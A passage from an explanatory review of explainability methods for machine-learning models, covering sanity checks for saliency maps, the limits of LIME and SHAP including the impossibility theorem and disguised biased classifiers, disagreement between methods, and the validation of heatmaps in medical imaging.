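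Despite this objection, a person who applies Guided Backpropagation to an ordinary photograph of one bird will still get a map that looks much the same whatever the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld repeated only the test with random weights, not the one with shuffled labels, and they present their findings mainly through example images. They conclude that if both methods pass a carefully designed version of the test, it may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

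The type of network matters as well as the type of image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs, and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the method. Guided Backpropagation passed easily on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, which leaves the method with no negative gradients to remove, so it works like an ordinary gradient map. A general verdict on Guided Backpropagation is therefore too broad, since the same method can behave very differently on two networks.

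A more technical critique came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They make two main points.

The first problem is with the similarity measures. SSIM multiplies a term for brightness by the term (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole expression. The test counts low similarity as good, so a method can get an excellent score by producing noise. In Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration figures, noise had a similarity of almost zero to everything. Gradients in ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this is one reason gradient maps do so well.

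Second, they argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and strong signals tend to dominate the next layer even if its weights are random. If one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive output after randomisation is at most about 6 per cent, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive.

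Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should also stay similar, because the network is still doing much the same thing. But a method would do better on the randomisation test if its map changed completely, even though that map would be less faithful.

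Binder and colleagues support this with a version of the erasure test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's score for its prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than gradient maps and Integrated Gradients, even though it had done worse on the randomisation test.

It is unclear how strongly this result supports the methods. Blurring an object's outline will probably disrupt almost any network that recognises objects, so a map that marks outlines could do well on this test without showing anything specific about the network or the label. Zheng and colleagues also attribute these methods' good results on erasure tests to how closely their maps resemble the input. Binder and colleagues admit that blurred images are artificial and that different ways of altering an image give different results.

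### What survives

These objections limit what the test can show, but much of the original finding still holds. Binder and colleagues say they do not dispute the test's premise that changing a model's weights should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their point about the lower layers is also weaker once those layers are random too, and Guided Backpropagation still gave recognisable pictures at that stage. The finding that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the label doesn't rely on randomisation.

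So the method reading of the claim seems right about a common use of Guided Backpropagation, which is to present its map of an ordinary photograph as the reason a ReLU network chose a particular label. This does not extend to all saliency maps. Gradient maps passed, and Binder and colleagues note from earlier work that Integrated Gradients passes if one keeps the signs.

Whether a method needs to pass the randomisation test depends on what it is used for. A developer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's mark on its X-rays needs a map that depends on what the network has learned, so a map that would look the same with random weights can't help her. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a map that fails may still be informative about the network's architecture. Someone who just wants to find the outline of an object may also not care whether the map depends on the weights.

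Nauta and colleagues point out, however, that passing is never enough. A program that printed fresh noise for every image would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests in its checklist for reporting explanations, but warns that a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Researchers have still sometimes treated a pass as a recommendation. One early reply to Adebayo and colleagues modified the gradient-times-input method so that the image faded when the weights became random, and was titled *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019).

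Randomised controls such as the random-weights test are quick to run and don't require a known correct explanation. Researchers have since used them beyond images, on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside language models.

### How researchers use the test now

Guided Backpropagation has not disappeared, though nobody seems to have counted how many people still use it. Wang and colleagues include it in their 2024 review without calling it obsolete, and in 2025 Zheng and colleagues still describe altering the backward pass as a popular approach.

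*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two new versions of the randomisation test in response to criticisms of it. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex a saliency map becomes after all the network's weights are randomised, instead of using similarity measures.

Many researchers have kept closer to the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the layer-by-layer randomisation from the top and uses the unsigned rank correlation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises from the top in one run and from the bottom in another, and also randomises layers separately. Starting from the bottom partly answers Binder and colleagues, because it destroys the strong signals in the lower layers first. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers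 and relies on SSIM. It acknowledges the published criticisms and calls the test a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results for fully randomised networks and deliberately omits SSIM.

Whether a map passes this test can still depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from a trained and a randomised network using cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that are identical up to scale. One kind of map appears to fail clearly on this measure, with a score of 0.963, but only 10.9 per cent of the top tenth of regions in each map overlapped, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, so their cosine similarity was high even though they highlighted different places. Two other methods also had cosine scores close to 1 and did well on erasure tests. The researchers did not reject these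 methods, but say they interpret the good erasure results cautiously.

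## LIME and SHAP: scores for the features behind a prediction

LIME and SHAP give each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. Unlike gradient maps, which require access to the inside of a network, they need only a model's outputs, so people can apply them to almost any model, including the several hundred decision trees at Maria's bank. Mainali and Weber found that few papers that use SHAP evaluate its scores.

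Critics of LIME and SHAP mostly dispute what the scores mean and whether that is what users want to know. They do not accuse these methods of ignoring the model, a criticism made of Guided Backpropagation.

### How LIME works

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in 2016. To explain Maria's refusal, the program invents a few thousand applicants by randomly altering her details, and runs the bank's model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features. Applicants who resemble Maria count for more in the fit. The weights of the simple model are the explanation, so a large weight on debt means debt counted heavily in cases like hers.

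Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as a search for the linear model g that minimises

Σ_{x'} π_x(x') · [f(x') − g(x')]² + Ω(g).

Here f is the bank's model, x is Maria and each x' is an invented applicant. The squared term penalises differences between the predictions of g and f, and π_x(x') is larger for applicants closer to Maria. Ω(g) is the number of features with a non-zero weight, so minimising it favours short explanations.

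Whoever runs LIME has to choose how to alter the data and how quickly π_x falls with distance, because the formula specifies neither. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, complain that LIME's inventors never defined which features would be correct to highlight, and that the algorithm therefore serves as the definition of importance.

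### Shapley values

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in the set S. In a model with p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

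φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. In other words, we reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how far the expected output moves when we reveal feature j, and average over all orders. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j. The scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output.

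With two features there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Each extra feature doubles the number of sets. With 31 features, each score depends on more than a billion sets, so SHAP programs often use only a sample of them. A common version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model much as LIME does, but takes π_x and Ω from game theory.

The formula does not specify how to treat a feature as unknown, and most models cannot run with a missing value. The usual solution is to fill in values from other people in the data, even when those values don't fit the known features. An alternative, conditional SHAP, uses only values that are likely given the known features. The two methods can produce very different scores.

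### A feature that says nothing about the target

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, although blood pressure depends partly on age. Let z be the part of a patient's blood pressure that matters for the disease, and d the part due to age. They are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We measure the total, x₁ = z + d, and know the age-related part, x₂ = d. The ideal model is f = x₁ − x₂, because it recovers z exactly.

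On its own, x₂ contains no information about z. The model uses it only to remove the effect of age from x₁. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a *suppressor variable*.

Consider a patient with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, for whom the model's output is 1. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | Usual SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 3 | 1.5 |
| x₂ only | −2 | 0 |
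| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we know only x₁, the usual version fills in x₂ with its average of 0 and gets 3 − 0 = 3. The conditional version takes into account that a high x₁ probably comes with a high x₂. If z and d have the same distribution, the best guess is that each contributed half of the 3, so the expected output is 1.5. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

- usual SHAP: φ₁ = ½(3) + ½(1 + 2) = 3 and φ₂ = ½(−2) + ½(1 − 3) = −2
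- conditional SHAP: φ₁ = ½(1.5) + ½(1) = 1.25 and φ₂ = ½(0) + ½(1 − 1.5) = −0.25.

LIME would be fitting a weighted sum to a model that already is one, so it would return weights close to 1 and −1.

All three methods give x₂ a score, even though it is unrelated to the disease. The −0.25 is at least easy to interpret, because once we know x₁, learning x₂ lowers our estimate of z from 1.5 to 1. The −2 is more misleading, because a reader would probably conclude that the patient's age was strong evidence against the disease. A patient with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 7 has the same z and gets the same output, but the scores are 8 and −7.

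Haufe and colleagues argue that this undermines several recommended uses of such scores. LIME's inventors imagined a doctor using the symptoms that LIME highlights to decide whether to trust a diagnosis of flu. In our example, a doctor who knew that age was irrelevant to the disease might reject a perfect model. An auditor who found a high score for gender could not infer that the model favours one gender, because the model might be using gender to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature.

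The scores are no better as advice, because x₂ cannot fall on its own. If d dropped by 1, x₁ and x₂ would both drop by 1 and the output would stay the same. Yet a negative score for x₂ suggests that the patient's predicted risk would rise if x₂ fell.

The erasure test from earlier sections would not reveal the problem. Setting x₂ to zero for every patient raises the model's average squared error from 0 to 1, so a high score for x₂ would pass the test as faithful. Using an interpretable model would not help either, since x₁ − x₂ is about as simple as a model can be and people could misread its weights in the same way.

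Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real data, but they argue from constructed examples and do not estimate how often suppressors cause serious misreadings. They also accept that many of the usual interpretations are valid when features are independent of one another.

### The case for the scores

A defender of SHAP can reply that the score of −2 is correct in this example, because the model does subtract x₂. The score describes only the function x₁ − x₂, and the mistake is to read it as a fact about the disease or as advice to the patient.

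This defence relies on a distinction that Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. An explanation can be true of the process that generated the data, or it can be faithful to the model, even if the model has learned to rely on something irrelevant.

In the usual version of SHAP, a feature that the model never uses has an exact score of zero, because the values we fill in for it don't affect the model's output. A non-zero score therefore proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, unless the score is just a small sampling error.

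Conditional SHAP lacks this guarantee. Suppose the bank's files record both monthly and annual income, and the model uses only the monthly figure. Each figure can be calculated from the other, so conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them, even though the model ignores annual income. The version that gave the more sensible result for blood pressure is therefore less reliable for identifying which features the model uses.

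So the defence is right that the suppressor example does not show SHAP to be wrong about the model. But people also want to know how the model would respond to a change, and this too is a question about the fitted function. Suppose Maria has high debts and a recent move, and we compare her with a reference applicant who has neither. Here are three models the bank might use, with a risk of 1 meaning certain refusal:

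| Model | Risk with both | Risk with debts only | Risk with move only | SHAP scores for debts and move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only if both are present | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Refuses if either is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Adds half a point for each | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ and ½ |

If Maria pays off her debts, the first model accepts her, the second still refuses her and the third halves its estimate of her risk. The SHAP scores are the same for all three models, and they are correct in the sense that they follow the formula.

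### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is much more general. Its theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over some reference data. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME.

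Suppose we want to know whether Maria's predicted risk rises or falls as her income changes slightly, and we have to decide from her scores. Let *specificity* be the probability that we answer correctly when the risk rises, and *sensitivity* the same probability when it falls, each for the model on which our rule does worst. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

We could get a total of 1 by tossing a coin. The same limit applies to any two ways the output might vary near Maria's income, such as changing and staying the same.

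We can see why from a model that uses only income. If it gives Maria a risk of 0.6 and its average over the reference data is 0.4, completeness fixes the score for income at 0.2. The score can be 0.2 whether the risk is rising, falling or flat near Maria's income, because we can adjust the model's outputs at distant incomes to keep the average at 0.4.

This argument depends on the theorem's conditions. The feature must vary continuously around Maria's value, and the reference data must include values outside the range we are asking about. The set of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near Maria with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this last condition. Linear models do not, and SHAP can correctly recover their behaviour.

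The theorem is also about the worst case. It shows that any rule we choose will fail on some model, but leaves open whether it will fail on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They then checked whether the scores could predict which direction of change raised the output, and which features had an unusually large effect.

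SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because both describe the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, where Bilodeau and colleagues treated every pixel as a feature, all the methods performed close to chance.

Together, the theorem and the experiment are strong evidence against using a single SHAP score to tell someone like Maria what to change. They are weaker evidence against other uses. The theorem covers only scores for one case at a time, and an analyst who plotted SHAP scores for thousands of applicants against income might learn a good deal from the pattern.

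*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result that needs only a very simple function and one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score whole groups of features.

Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg discussed another positive result. SHAP correctly recovers a model that adds up separate effects of each feature, and an extended version that also scores combinations of features can recover more complex models. Maria's score for the combination of debts and move would be 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the third, so readers could tell the models apart. But the extended version must score combinations as large as the largest interaction in the model, and a deep network with many features may have far too many combinations for anyone to read. The guarantee is therefore most useful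 for models that people could understand without SHAP.

### Explanations that hide a biased model

Both LIME and the usual version of SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, some of which would almost never occur in real data. In the blood pressure example, SHAP might combine x₁ = 3 with x₂ = −2, which implies z = 5, five standard deviations above the mean. The formula x₁ − x₂ still gives a sensible output for this input, but a network trained without such patients might not.

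Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. One of their three datasets covered defendants in Florida and included risk scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. On that dataset, they built classifiers that judged real defendants by race alone but looked harmless to anyone examining them with LIME or SHAP. LIME did not rank race as these classifiers' most important feature for any defendant in the test data.

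The disguise worked less well on SHAP, which still ranked race first for about a third of the defendants in one version of the experiment. It also changed some predictions. The classifiers designed to hide bias from SHAP agreed with the undisguised biased ones on only 75 to 91 per cent of test cases, depending on the dataset.

LIME's scores were arguably correct about how the function behaved on LIME's artificial inputs, but they would not help a regulator who wanted to know how it treated actual defendants. The experiment does not show that such disguises occur in practice or that honest developers would produce one by accident. But it does show that regulators cannot rely on a reassuring report from LIME or SHAP to clear a model if its owner wants to hide how it works.

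Hullman reports that von Luxburg made a broader argument about such conflicts of interest. A company explaining a refused loan, von Luxburg said, can choose from so many methods and settings that it can easily find an explanation that is faithful by some definition but still hides what matters. On this view, a legal right to an explanation gives applicants little protection.

### When the methods disagree

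Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One recalled a refused loan for which one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another as a reason against it. This data scientist thought the prediction could be trusted given the first explanation but not the second.

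Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 most important words in the same position.

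LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole image regions, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of only 0.001.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the blood pressure example, LIME, usual SHAP and conditional SHAP gave three different pairs of scores, each correct by its own definition. Some of Krishna and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The other two multiply gradients by the input, or by its distance from a reference point, to estimate how much each feature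 contributed to the output.

If that is the main cause of disagreement, users should choose a method according to what they want to know. Few seem to do so. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP two thirds of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7 per cent of the time it was. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it had been published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which shows only that the explanation is plausible.

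Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of responses showed people either using arbitrary rules of thumb to settle disagreements or not knowing how to settle them. The figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. This may spare users some confusion, but greater agreement would not show that the explanations were right, since two methods can be wrong in the same way. For example, both LIME and SHAP give scores to suppressors.

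### A benchmark with known answers

To find out which method is right, researchers need cases where they know the correct scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built such cases in 2026 from pictures of artificial birds with removable parts. They turned the birds into black silhouettes and trained a network to tell 47 types apart. They removed one part at a time, such as a wing, and recorded how much the network's output changed. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures were similar to ones the network had been trained on.

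They also converted the birds' outlines into time series and created a table with three features. For the table, a feature's correct score was the change in the model's output when they lowered that feature by one hundredth of its range.

The benchmark covers nine methods, counting two versions of one method separately, but only LIME and KernelSHAP were run on all three types of data. The table below gives the average overlap between each method's scores and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

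| Data | LIME | KernelSHAP | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) |
| Time series | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.52 (RISE) |
| Table | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.98 (gradients) |

DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input, and RISE hides random parts of the input and observes the effect on the prediction.

The near-perfect score for gradients on the table is less impressive because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the correct answer in almost exactly that way. KernelSHAP compared each case with a reference point at zero, which could be far from the case itself. Its lower score may mainly reflect that it measures something else, which would be consistent with the defence.

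The silhouettes are a fairer test of LIME and SHAP, because removing a wing is close to what these methods simulate when they hide a region of an image, so their poor scores there count more heavily against them. The settings may partly explain those scores, though. KernelSHAP used only 25 samples per image, and both methods relied on a program that divides images into regions of similar colour, which is unlikely to separate a black wing from a black body. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that LIME and KernelSHAP distinguished the bird from the background fairly well but did not assign importance to the right parts. For the time series, the researchers suggest that KernelSHAP did badly because it treated every moment as an independent feature, and perhaps also because they used a small reference set to save time.

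Someone who uses SHAP with its default settings could easily make similar choices without knowing how much they matter. On real data, they would have no correct scores to compare with SHAP's, so they could miss the problem.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether the output responds to a feature, a user can try random values near the original and see whether the output changes.

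They calculate how many tries this takes if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Their example aims to detect a change of more than 1 per cent in the output when features vary by 5 per cent. By their formula, five tries would detect the effect of a single feature at least 92 per cent of the time. For ten features that vary together, getting above 90 per cent would take roughly 20,000 tries. The method is therefore practical for a few features, but the number of tries it needs rises quickly as the number of features grows.

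Maria's question is simple enough to answer this way. The bank could lower her monthly debt payments from €900 to €700 in its system, run the model again and tell her whether the result is still a refusal. Staff should also update anything else that would change with her payments. If she used her savings to pay off part of the debt, for example, they should enter the lower savings too. Otherwise the bank would make the same mistake as someone who lowers x₂ without changing x₁.

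## Heatmaps and explanations in medicine

Researchers who develop explanation methods often justify the work by saying that doctors will not accept a bare answer from a machine. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) opens with an invented version of this argument, in which the speaker has a model that gives the right answer but can't just tell the doctor "my neural network says this patient has cancer!" Lipton shares the unease about using such models in medicine, but he objects that the people who make this argument have rarely asked doctors what they want to know.

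Doctors may want things that no explanation method can provide. Lipton gives an example from lending, in which someone insists that the program understand what a loan is. A doctor might want to know whether the features a model relies on cause the disease. Training a model only to predict labels from examples cannot establish whether a feature causes the disease or is merely correlated with it, and Lipton points out that this is as true of linear models as of neural networks. A doctor who wants to know how often the model misses a tumour needs an error rate, which an explanation does not provide.

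Lipton also rejects a common argument by opponents of explainability that doctors cannot explain their own decisions either. He says people's explanations are incomplete and sometimes dishonest, but they draw on knowledge of how the world works. He adds that even the people who make this argument ask others for explanations all the time.

In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Anna Goldenberg, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrests, says that doctors are suspicious of a system unless they can see which clinical factors it considers. But she also says that they don't need to know exactly how it works, and that they will "throw some cases against the system and see what it does". Doctors can do that without any explanation method. Neither Goldenberg nor Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, asks for a heatmap. Kohane is more worried that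 no one really knows how well the new models work.

### Do heatmaps mark the right place?

Heatmaps are nevertheless a standard explanation for medical images, and many companies that sell software for reading chest X-rays display them. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) notes that many studies have used them to "rationalize model prediction" and to show where an abnormality is. Researchers can check the location by asking radiologists to mark the abnormality and comparing their marks with the heatmap.

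One such comparison used 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two experienced radiologists outlined every instance of ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, and the researchers treated these outlines as correct. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree. The researchers applied seven heatmap methods to networks trained to detect the findings and converted each heatmap into an outline by keeping only its brighter pixels.

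They measured agreement in two ways. *Intersection over union* is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. If a radiologist outlines 20 cm², the heatmap covers 40 cm², and they overlap by 12 cm², the score is 12 / (20 + 40 − 12) = 0.25. The *hit rate*, a more lenient measure, is the share of heatmaps whose brightest point falls inside the radiologist's outline.

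Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap score was 24 per cent lower than the three radiologists' and its hit rate was 29 per cent lower. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the overlap score was 76 per cent lower than the radiologists'. The researchers suspect that this is partly due to low resolution. Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which the program stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels across.

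For two findings, however, the outlines from Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the correct ones more than the three radiologists' outlines did. Even on an enlarged heart, the finding where the radiologists did best, their average overlap was only 0.72.

The results for tubes, pacemakers and other devices are harder to excuse, because the network detected them very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the brightest point of the heatmap lay on a device in only about 36 per cent of the X-rays that showed one. A network's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its heatmaps are in the right place.

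*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes this comparison as one of the few systematic tests of heatmaps in medicine. In another, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia. All eight failed at least one of the tests, and they performed worse than networks trained specifically to locate these conditions.

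Arun and colleagues also ran the randomisation test from Adebayo and colleagues. Five of the eight methods failed it on the collapsed-lung data, but only two failed on the pneumonia data, so at least three failed on collapsed lung and passed on pneumonia. A hospital could not assume that a method that passed on pneumonia would also pass on another disease.

Another test was whether separately trained networks produced similar heatmaps. Most of the methods were less consistent than the specialised networks. This is a serious fault in heatmaps meant to locate disease, since the lesion is in the same place whichever network is used, but it is less serious in heatmaps meant to explain a network. Two networks may reach the same diagnoses using different cues, and faithful heatmaps should then differ.

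Arun and colleagues recommend locating abnormalities with a network trained for that purpose. This seems sensible, although experts have to mark many scans by hand to train one. Its output would also describe the patient, and would not explain why a different network had diagnosed pneumonia.

Heatmaps may do even worse on three-dimensional scans, which consist of many slices. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist assessed 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core. The researchers were comparing Grad-CAM with their own method and relied on one radiologist, so another team might find a smaller gap between the two methods.

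When a heatmap method does badly on a test, researchers sometimes question the test. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that keeps only part of a chest X-ray, chosen according to the heatmap, and records the network's score for its prediction as that part grows. A good heatmap should make the score rise quickly. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this test, worse than a random mask, which scored 0.683. The researchers advised using the test with caution, because it disagreed with another measure and with their own impression that Grad-CAM's maps were more focused.

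They may be right, since a network can react strangely to an X-ray with most of it missing. But a heatmap can look focused without being faithful, so their visual impression is weak evidence.

### Why marking the lesion is not enough

When a heatmap misses the lesion, the network may have relied on something irrelevant, and the heatmap may show this correctly. It is also possible that the network relied on the lesion and the heatmap is wrong, or that both are at fault. The researchers who compared heatmaps with radiologists say they could not tell which had happened. They were especially worried that a hospital might reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap.

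A heatmap that covers the lesion is also ambiguous. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A network that had learned to detect the tube would do well on patients already treated and badly on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A faithful heatmap would highlight the tube, but on a grid of 14 × 14 cells the bright area would probably cover part of the collapsed lung as well, and a radiologist who saw it there would have no reason to object.

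Location alone can also produce a good score. The heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so if a program always marked the middle of the chest without using the image, its marks would overlap with most enlarged hearts.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept a similar point. When a heatmap highlights an area that a doctor recognises as a kidney, they write, we do not know whether the machine has recognised a kidney too. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, and the heatmap does not show which pattern of pixels the network responded to.

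To test whether a network relies on the tube, someone could digitally remove the tube from the X-rays and run the network again. If the predicted probability of a collapsed lung falls sharply while the lung looks the same, the network was using the tube. This would be better evidence than the heatmap, provided the editing left no traces that the network might respond to.

### What researchers check in cancer imaging

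Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024 that applied explanation methods to scans for cancer. In 305 of them, the researchers used only post hoc explanations, most often some kind of visualisation. Fotopoulos and colleagues recorded whether each study reported any validation of its explanations:

| Validation of the explanations | Studies |
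|---|---|
| None reported | 178 |
| Some reported | 193 |
| – by experts or users | 104 |
| – by mixed methods | 74 |
| – by quantitative metrics | 10 |
| – against clinical knowledge | 8 |

The last four rows add up to 196 because some studies belong to more than one category. More than ten studies may have measured something, because the 74 with mixed methods could include some that did.

The most common check was to ask experts or users. An oncologist who confirms that a heatmap covers a tumour shows only that the heatmap is plausible. Comparing diagnoses made with and without the heatmap could show whether it is useful. The category includes both kinds of evidence, so the 104 studies were not necessarily all successful tests.

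Fotopoulos and colleagues found some validation in 52 per cent of studies, a much higher share than the 19 per cent that Mainali and Weber found among applications of SHAP and LIME. But Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded papers that mentioned explainability without methodological detail. Their figure would probably have been lower if they had included those papers.

Few of these systems seem to have reached patients. Only 45 of the 371 studies described integrating the model into a system that supports clinical decisions, and even fewer deployed it in clinical practice. Fotopoulos and colleagues warn that without better validation, explainability could become a "checkbox" feature. For now, weak validation probably affects what researchers claim in papers more than how patients are treated.

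Studies that do involve medical staff also have problems. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues found 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical practitioners had evaluated explanations. Few of the researchers tested whether their results were statistically significant, and many assessed an explanation without comparing it with anything. Babakov and colleagues say that the lack of significance testing has led to overly optimistic conclusions. The lack of comparisons may matter more, because a doctor who rates a heatmap as useful might have rated the prediction alone just as highly.

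### Do explanations improve diagnoses?

According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, U.S. regulatory guidance has called for AI models to include explanations, partly so that clinicians make fewer errors when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations have this effect.

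The researchers recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states, and showed them nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them. The explanations were image-based. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

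The clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. That gain combines the benefit of the predictions with any benefit of the explanations, so it does not by itself show that the explanations helped.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy fell below the baseline with the biased models. It fell by 2.3 points less among clinicians who saw explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations therefore did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, although they may have helped modestly.

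The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps clearly highlighted the biased models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The heatmaps therefore do not seem to have been at fault, yet clinicians who saw them still made worse diagnoses. Perhaps the clinicians did not know that a network can use bone density as a sign of age, in which case a highlighted bone would have meant little to them. Jabbour concludes that researchers need to find ways to explain a model's reasons so that clinicians can understand them.

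This is close to an ideal test of whether heatmaps lend credibility to bad models. If explanations had made the biased models more persuasive, clinicians who saw them should have been less accurate than those who did not, and there was no sign of this, at least among these clinicians. The experiment is equally strong evidence against the idea that heatmaps let clinicians notice bad models, which is the benefit regulators hoped for.

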